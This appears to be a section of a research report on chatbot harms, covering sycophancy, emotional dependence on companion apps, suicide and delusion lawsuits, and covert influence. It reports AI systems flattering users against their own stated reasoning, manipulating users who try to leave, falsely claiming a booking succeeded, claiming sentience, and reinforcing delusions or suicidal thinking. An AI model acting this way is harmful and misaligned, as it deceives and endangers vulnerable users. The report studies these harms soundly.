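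Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 50 to 89 percent of the failures that Tang's team analysed in such models, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie, but its answer agreed anyway. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but these findings are evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of the failures. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, and models weakened their position in 44 percent of the turns that used one.

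Few real users would argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about traffic lights, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts. The results matter most for people who keep returning to the same belief. All four models would look better in a shorter test.

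*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, also found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview was more sycophantic over several turns than in a single turn. These tests cannot show whether sycophancy has fallen since 2025, because they use different questions and define failure differently.

### What reduces it

The most direct countermeasure is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the worked example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20 percent however hard the provider optimised. Shapira's team proved that such a penalty is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophantic answers.

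Applying the penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it. The provider must also know that the user is wrong. This is feasible for facts, but much harder when the chatbot has heard only one side of a quarrel between friends.

Providers can also change the training examples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues trained models on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. The models then followed users' opinions less.

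Williams's team had less success with two other methods. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the model stopped falsely claiming success and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

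Making a chatbot sound less human is unlikely to help much. Cheng's team compared a friendly style with a machine-like one and found no significant difference in how flattery affected people's judgments. Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers is not a reliable solution either. In *SPINE*, the reasoning version of the small open model Olmo gave in to stereotypes 62 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the ordinary chat version, and both did about equally badly on false claims.

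### When agreement is the right answer

A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, and a provider that punished all agreement would make it needlessly contrary. When human advisers in Cheng's study took a clear position on a general advice question, they endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models did so more often, which the researchers accept may not always be harmful. Personal problems also often have no correct answer, and someone who has just lost a parent may reasonably want comfort more than a review of their decisions.

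This objection is weak when applied to factual errors, because few people who ask a medical question would knowingly choose a kind answer over a correct one. It is stronger for personal advice, where critics of flattery risk replacing the user's judgment with their own.

Users' high ratings are weak evidence that they want flattery. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often whether the chatbot flattered or criticised them. Many apparently thought they were getting an independent opinion. Their ratings show that they enjoyed the answer, but they might not have chosen flattery if they had recognised it.

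A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is upset and still say that they owe a friend an apology. Ibrahim's results suggest that providers will have to train chatbots deliberately to combine comfort with honesty. OpenAI planned to offer a choice of personalities because no single default could suit everyone's taste. That would give users more control, but someone who chose a warmer personality might not realise that it could also make more mistakes.

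## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattering answers may keep coming back for more, and eventually feel low without them. Researchers call this emotional dependence. They have no agreed clinical definition of it for chatbots, and mostly measure it with questionnaires, for example by asking how sad people feel when their conversations end.

Attachment to a chatbot is not necessarily harmful. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) says that users reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. The attachment was evidently strong, but people also grieve for things that did them good. Dependence does harm if it crowds out sleep or friends, or if someone keeps going back after the conversations have stopped helping.

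### How many people confide in chatbots

Most people who turn to AI for company or emotional support use a general assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before a trial. In the past year, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4 percent did so daily. Among these users, 68 percent had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship.

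Some children confide in chatbots. YouGov surveyed 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds for the think tank interface in June 2026. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 14 percent of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it, though that figure probably represents only a few dozen children. In the same age group, 40 percent said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the share was 26 percent based on parents' answers.

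Among the French teenagers, 59 percent of AI companion users and 45 percent of general-purpose AI users also said they spent more time with these tools than they would like. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 percent of all the teenagers surveyed. But Galissaire notes that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to look for a companion.

More young people find it easy to discuss personal issues with friends or parents than with chatbots. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 68 percent found it easy to talk to friends about such issues, compared with 61 percent for parents, 51 percent for chatbots and 37 percent for psychologists (Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026)).

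*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, more than three quarters of companion users would still have one. Companion users were lonelier on average, though Gallup could not establish why.

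### Features that foster attachment

Memory lets a chatbot ask how yesterday's exam went, as a friend might. It also makes switching to a rival product harder, since the new chatbot would have to learn about the user from scratch. Personalisation adapts the chatbot's tone and topics to the user. The chatbot is also available at any hour and never busy, which no friend can match. It may simulate feelings by telling users that it missed them or by describing experiences it has never had.

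These features can work together without any single message looking harmful. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a hypothetical companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. A parent reading any one of these messages might be pleased. Memory can also protect a child, because a chatbot that forgets a mention of suicide may miss the danger the next day.

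General assistants also increasingly seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate this behavior in 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating rose by 0.95 points a year.

### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o announced after four exchanges that it was leaving, and the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, they judged 37.4 percent of replies emotionally manipulative, for example because the chatbot protested that the user was leaving too soon or implied that it would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no manipulative replies, so such replies are evidently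 not inherent to companion apps.

The researchers regard the replies as a way of exploiting the moment when a user tries to leave. The companies have a motive to keep users in the app, since they earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. But the test shows only what the apps wrote, not why. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, for instance, and a language model may produce a dramatic farewell because it is imitating fiction.

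To measure the effect on real people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
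| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity explained much of it for the most successful reply, and anger contributed to the extra messages after all five. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were just being polite, such as one who offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

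This is good evidence of manipulation but weak evidence of dependence. In a further experiment, a chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic does not seem to need an existing bond. People stayed less than two minutes longer, and nobody checked whether they returned the next day. The tactic can also affect only people who say goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, only 12 to 23 percent contained a farewell, though long conversations contained one more often.

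User complaints may not stop companies from using the most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people the same replies from a fictional app, the clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint did not.

### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas also led the best-known research on the benefits of AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, which the researchers attribute largely to feeling heard. In one experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

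Companion chatbots seem to do more than distract people from loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

A longer trial at the University of British Columbia had a less favourable result. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text a student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam did no better than the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

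Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a human's support. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that people may need to give care as well as receive it. Another possible reason, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, is that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand. It is also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. First-year students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a companion might do more for an isolated elderly person.

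### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 981 participants by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Each participant used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

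In their revised paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the randomly assigned chatbot version or topic on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in, but this is only a correlation, since people who were already struggling may have chatted more.

Early accounts of the trial were more favourable to voice. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, linked voice to better emotional well-being after adjusting for time spent chatting. But the version people were assigned may have influenced how long they chatted, so adjusting for that time can make the groups less comparable and undo the benefit of random assignment.

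Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one. It tested whether some versions were worse than others over a month and found no clear difference.

### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, they found a direction in the internal numerical representation of text that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding this direction made the model warmer, more humorous and more likely to talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They set the strength with a multiplier, λ, from −1 to +1.

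The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Participants were still more attached to them, reporting 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a 6-point greater inclination to seek AI companionship in future. The sadness grew over the month even as participants felt less understood, though most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot.

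The researchers describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern also found in addiction. By their classification, 23 percent of participants showed it. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. If the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

The method placed everyone in one of four groups according to whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, so some of the 23 percent will have ended up in this group by chance, and the figure is not a rate of addiction. The difference between the chatbots is more informative, but it reflects changes in questionnaire answers over a month, not diagnoses.

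The study also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. On average, they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking models than to the distant ones, so this test only weakly supports the questionnaire results.

Attachment peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and was lower at full strength, perhaps because people found the most effusive model off-putting. The median model released in 2025 had an equivalent λ of 0.28, closer to the peak than to zero. A company could therefore increase attachment by making its assistant only moderately friendlier.

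Participants clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it made no difference to how engaging they found the chatbot and had little or no effect on most other outcomes. Relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing. These findings are relevant to the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which, as Roeingh explains, would by default stop chatbots from reusing a child's earlier conversations. However, the evidence comes from adults and short sessions, and memory may have more effect after a year than after a month.

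The relationship-seeking models had no measurable effect on emotional health (an estimated 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05) and no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. But discussing emotional topics left people slightly worse off than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, to find out whether the emotional conversations had done damage. Those who discussed emotions were no worse off than this group, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. This suggests that people who discussed their feelings missed out on a small benefit, but the comparison is tentative because the researchers had not assigned people at random between the two studies.

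### The heaviest users

A trial that asks people to chat for a few minutes a day reveals little about someone who chats for hours, and a few severely dependent people would hardly change its averages. Phang and colleagues looked for such people by using automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's records for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence, without anyone reading the text. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day.

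Most users in the sample had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a separate comparison of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. The trial found no significant effect of voice, so the difference probably arises because people choose voice for more personal conversations.

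The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies, in which the two groups differed less than one might expect. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey may have missed many of the most devoted voice users because it appeared on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

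These results about heavy use are all correlations. A study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year, checking on them every three months, gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. People who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later, with small effects of about the same size in both directions (404 Media). Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other. But the study was observational, and an event such as a divorce could increase both over several months.

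### How relief and dependence can both be real

The studies measured loneliness at different times, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. Suppose someone's loneliness is 60 on a 100-point scale every evening. A conversation with a companion chatbot lowers it to 50, but it returns to 60 by the next evening. An experiment that measures loneliness just before and after each conversation will find a 10-point benefit every time, while a trial that compares the first evening with the thirtieth will find no benefit.

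The person has learned that the companion reliably helps, so they keep going back and may miss it badly if it disappears. If the conversations also replace phone calls to a friend, their evening loneliness might gradually rise to 63. Each conversation would still bring 10 points of relief, so the person could truthfully say that the companion helps even as it makes them lonelier overall.

Whether chatbot use does more harm than good depends mostly on what the conversations replace. Even brief relief is worth having, and someone with no friend to call loses little by talking to a chatbot, but a teenager who stops seeing friends could lose much more. Phang and colleagues found that heavy users socialised less, but none of these trials establishes that chatbots cause people to withdraw from others. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to have a chatbot companion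 or go without one, let them use it as much as they liked, and record for a year or more how often they saw other people.

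## Suicide, delusion and distorted judgement in long conversations

The trials of emotional dependence tracked people's loneliness and habits for a few weeks. Families, clinicians and state governments have described much worse outcomes, in which people died by suicide or lost touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. Most of the related lawsuits are at an early stage, and much of the medical evidence is case reports.

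### How harm can build over many turns

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. Suppose a user believes that a neighbour is sending coded messages through the radio, and asks what last night's message meant, taking for granted that there was one. If the model offers an interpretation, its later replies will build on that answer and be less likely to express doubt. The user also has a new reason to believe in the messages, and may ask a question that assumes even more.

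Repeated agreement from a chatbot can persuade even a careful person. Suppose a user gives an idea a 10 percent chance of being true, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. After five agreements the user should be 78 percent sure, and after ten, 99 percent. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and the chance is still 10 percent.

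Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) modelled conversations with a flattering chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated users could drift into confident false beliefs even when the chatbot stated only facts, because it could select facts that suited their views. Knowing that the chatbot might be flattering them did not fully protect them.

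OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Longer conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards work equally well throughout. If one reply in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a conversation with ten replies has about a 1 percent chance of containing one, while a conversation with 500 replies has a 39 percent chance.

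### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in federal court. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reports.

The company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. Her ruling did not establish any of the plaintiff's factual allegations, because a court assumes they are true when it decides whether a case may continue.

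The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. According to ABC 17 News, the agreement covers the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not immediately disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). No jury weighed the evidence, so the case produced no finding on whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

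### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

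Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025) and that it drew him further into hopelessness when a person might have urged him to get help. They say it changed from a homework assistant into a "suicide coach" and kept validating whatever he expressed (Courthouse News). They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the conversations continued anyway.

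OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also attributed any harm to his misuse or "unintended use" of the product. The AI Act's classification relies on a similar distinction between intended and unintended use, though a US court does not have to accept it as a defence.

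Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot that recommends help 100 times can still give dangerous replies in between. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely both that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT and that a bad reply would have harmed him. A jury would need to see the full conversations, because each side has a reason to quote selectively.

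On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Adam's father had opposed the grouping, but the plaintiffs in seven other cases had requested it. Those seven cases' plaintiffs blamed design features such as memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. Living users, including Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, brought three of the seven cases and say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

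By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases are still some way from trial, because Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service.

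Charbel Habib is one of the newest plaintiffs. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and later romanticised death when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If this is true, the mentor role made despair seem wise. Mathias died about six months after OpenAI announced improvements to how ChatGPT handles suicidal users, so the case may test how well they worked.

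In a separate federal case, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions before he killed another person and himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a judge let the case proceed. The judge considered whether it overlapped too much with a case in state court and did not assess the allegation.

### The states' lawsuits of October 2026

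On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). For example, they say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also say it makes users dependent by flattering them and imitating human emotion, and they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

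Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas followed in October, claiming that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers introduced in August. The company accepted that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

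The number of states suing OpenAI adds little to the evidence, because the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages and are closer to one investigation than to eight. A state can also win a deception claim by showing that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The lawsuits may still force OpenAI to disclose what it knew about the risks.

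### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI used automated detection to estimate what share of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users (Zeff, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). Multiplying each share by 800 million gives the number of people.

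| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. If the shares had stayed constant while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion users, the first row would now be 840,000 people and each of the others 1.8 million.

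OpenAI warns that small measurement errors can matter a great deal when a sign is this rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of users are suicidal, and the software detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 0.19 percent of users, and just over half of those will be false alarms. The software can also miss people, such as someone who never mentions their plan.

Even perfect detection would count only distress that appears in conversations, regardless of its cause. It would count someone who was suicidal before using ChatGPT the same way as someone whose despair deepened while using it. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,400 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

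If ChatGPT responded well to 99 percent of the suicidal users in the table, it would still respond badly to 12,000 people a week.

### Case reports of delusion

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Joseph Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest published case, that of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered after hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later, after she stopped the medication and continued using chatbots heavily.

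The chatbot may have contributed to the relapse, but she had also restarted a prescription stimulant, which can itself trigger psychosis. Before the first episode, she had been short of sleep. The logs are strong evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but they don't show whether she would have become ill without it.

Collections of cases have similar problems. *Delusions by Design?* (Morrin et al., 2025) examined 17 cases, drawing largely on media reports. Users in these cases commonly believed that they had experienced a spiritual awakening, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. The media favour striking stories, and their reports often lack a full medical history.

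Danish researchers led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard instead searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms. The 38 cases cannot show how common such harm is, because clinicians may not have asked about chatbots or recorded the answer. The records also rarely establish whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first.

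*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were both much more common in longer conversations. These statements may have kept people talking, or they may have been more common only because longer conversations left more time for them. The researchers chose people who reported harm, so these percentages can't be used as estimates for ordinary users.

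### Tests of chatbots' responses

Controlled tests send the same messages to several chatbots, so there is no uncertainty about what the user said earlier. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues submitted 30 questions about suicide 100 times each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Clinicians had rated the risk of answering each question directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and no chatbot directly answered the very-high-risk ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. However, a single question is an easy test because the chatbot has no long conversation to continue.

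*The Psychogenic Machine* (Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in 12-turn conversations in which simulated users developed delusions and then asked for help with something dangerous. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and they did worse when the user hinted at the danger without stating it.

Newer models vary more. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Luke Nicholls and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same increasingly delusional conversation and assessed their replies at three points in it. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro responded unsafely and tended to get worse as the conversation grew. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded much more safely, and the longer conversation prompted them to intervene more strongly. Safeguards therefore don't have to weaken as a conversation grows, since a model can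 also use the earlier messages to recognise that someone is ill.

OpenAI also reported large improvements in its own tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, its automated grader scored an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the version released in August 2025. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77 to 91 percent. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers on these topics from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

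OpenAI selected these conversations because models tend to fail them, so the low scores do not mean that ChatGPT mishandled most real conversations. OpenAI also defined good behaviour itself. The clinicians who rated the answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion. Testing replies also cannot show how many deaths better replies prevent.

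### Distorted judgement without a crisis

Long before anyone needs a hospital, a chatbot can lead people to believe false things or to make decisions that are not really their own. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, is partly the work of Anthropic researchers. Automated software searched for three problems:

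- Distorted beliefs about reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting them. Severe potential for this appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.
- Distorted value judgements, for example when Claude told a user that their partner was toxic. Severe potential appeared in about 1 in 2,100.
- Distorted actions, for example when Claude wrote an entire message to a partner and the user sent it unchanged. Severe potential appeared in about 1 in 6,000.

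Milder forms occurred in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

The word "potential" matters because the researchers usually could not see what users did afterwards. In some conversations, however, users said they had sent a message Claude had written and regretted it. At the time, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more highly than others. Their ratings fell below average when they had evidently acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs, probably because they still held them. A provider that relies on ratings would therefore miss the most thoroughly misled users.

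These patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. The researchers could not establish why. Claude may have changed, or people may have begun to trust it with more personal decisions.

### People whom chatbots have helped

Some chatbots have improved people's symptoms in randomised trials. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for mental health treatment, in a trial of 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31 percent among users with anxiety. People on a waiting list improved less.

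The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help, but staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, which does not normally happen with a general assistant. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also makes it look more effective, since people who know they are waiting may expect no improvement.

Evidence about suicide is weaker. For a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them reported, without being asked, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Neither these students nor people who blame a chatbot for a crisis can know what would have happened without the chatbot, so there is no good reason to believe only one group.

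If some users benefit from talking to a chatbot about suicide, a provider could cause deaths by making its chatbot end every conversation that mentions it. Someone awake at three in the morning may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person. A reply that keeps them talking while directing them to human help might be safer than a refusal.

### Data that would settle causation

Providers could test a new safeguard in a randomised trial without exposing anyone to extra danger. They would give it to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else a year later, and researchers would, with users' consent, compare hospital admissions and deaths in the two groups. If the safeguard cut suicides from 12 to 10 per 100,000 users a year, the trial would need a little over 4 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few medical trials could recruit that many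 people, but ChatGPT has well over 100 times as many weekly users. Psychiatric admissions are more common than suicides, so a trial that counted them could be smaller.

Such a trial would measure only the effect of one safeguard. To estimate the total effect of chatbots, researchers could check whether admissions rose among users soon after sudden changes that users did not choose, such as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. That update lasted only a few days, so a longer-lasting change would be more informative.

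In individual cases, complete, dated conversation logs could show whether a delusion or suicidal plan appeared before the chatbot encouraged it. Medical records could then help separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of lost sleep, medication or an earlier illness. Researchers need companies to share the logs and health services to share the medical records, either voluntarily or under an order from a court or regulator.

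## Persuasion and covert influence by assistants

The delusions that chatbots reinforce in long conversations usually start with the user. An assistant can also push people towards a view chosen by someone else, such as its provider, an advertiser or a political campaign. It can also mislead people by mistake.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh and reject, while manipulation gets around their judgement, for example by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or hiding the attempt to influence them. Philosophers disagree about which of these features is essential. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. By that definition, a companion app that openly begs users not to leave may not be manipulating them, although De Freitas's team classed such replies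 as manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead asks whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity for reflection, which begging probably does not.

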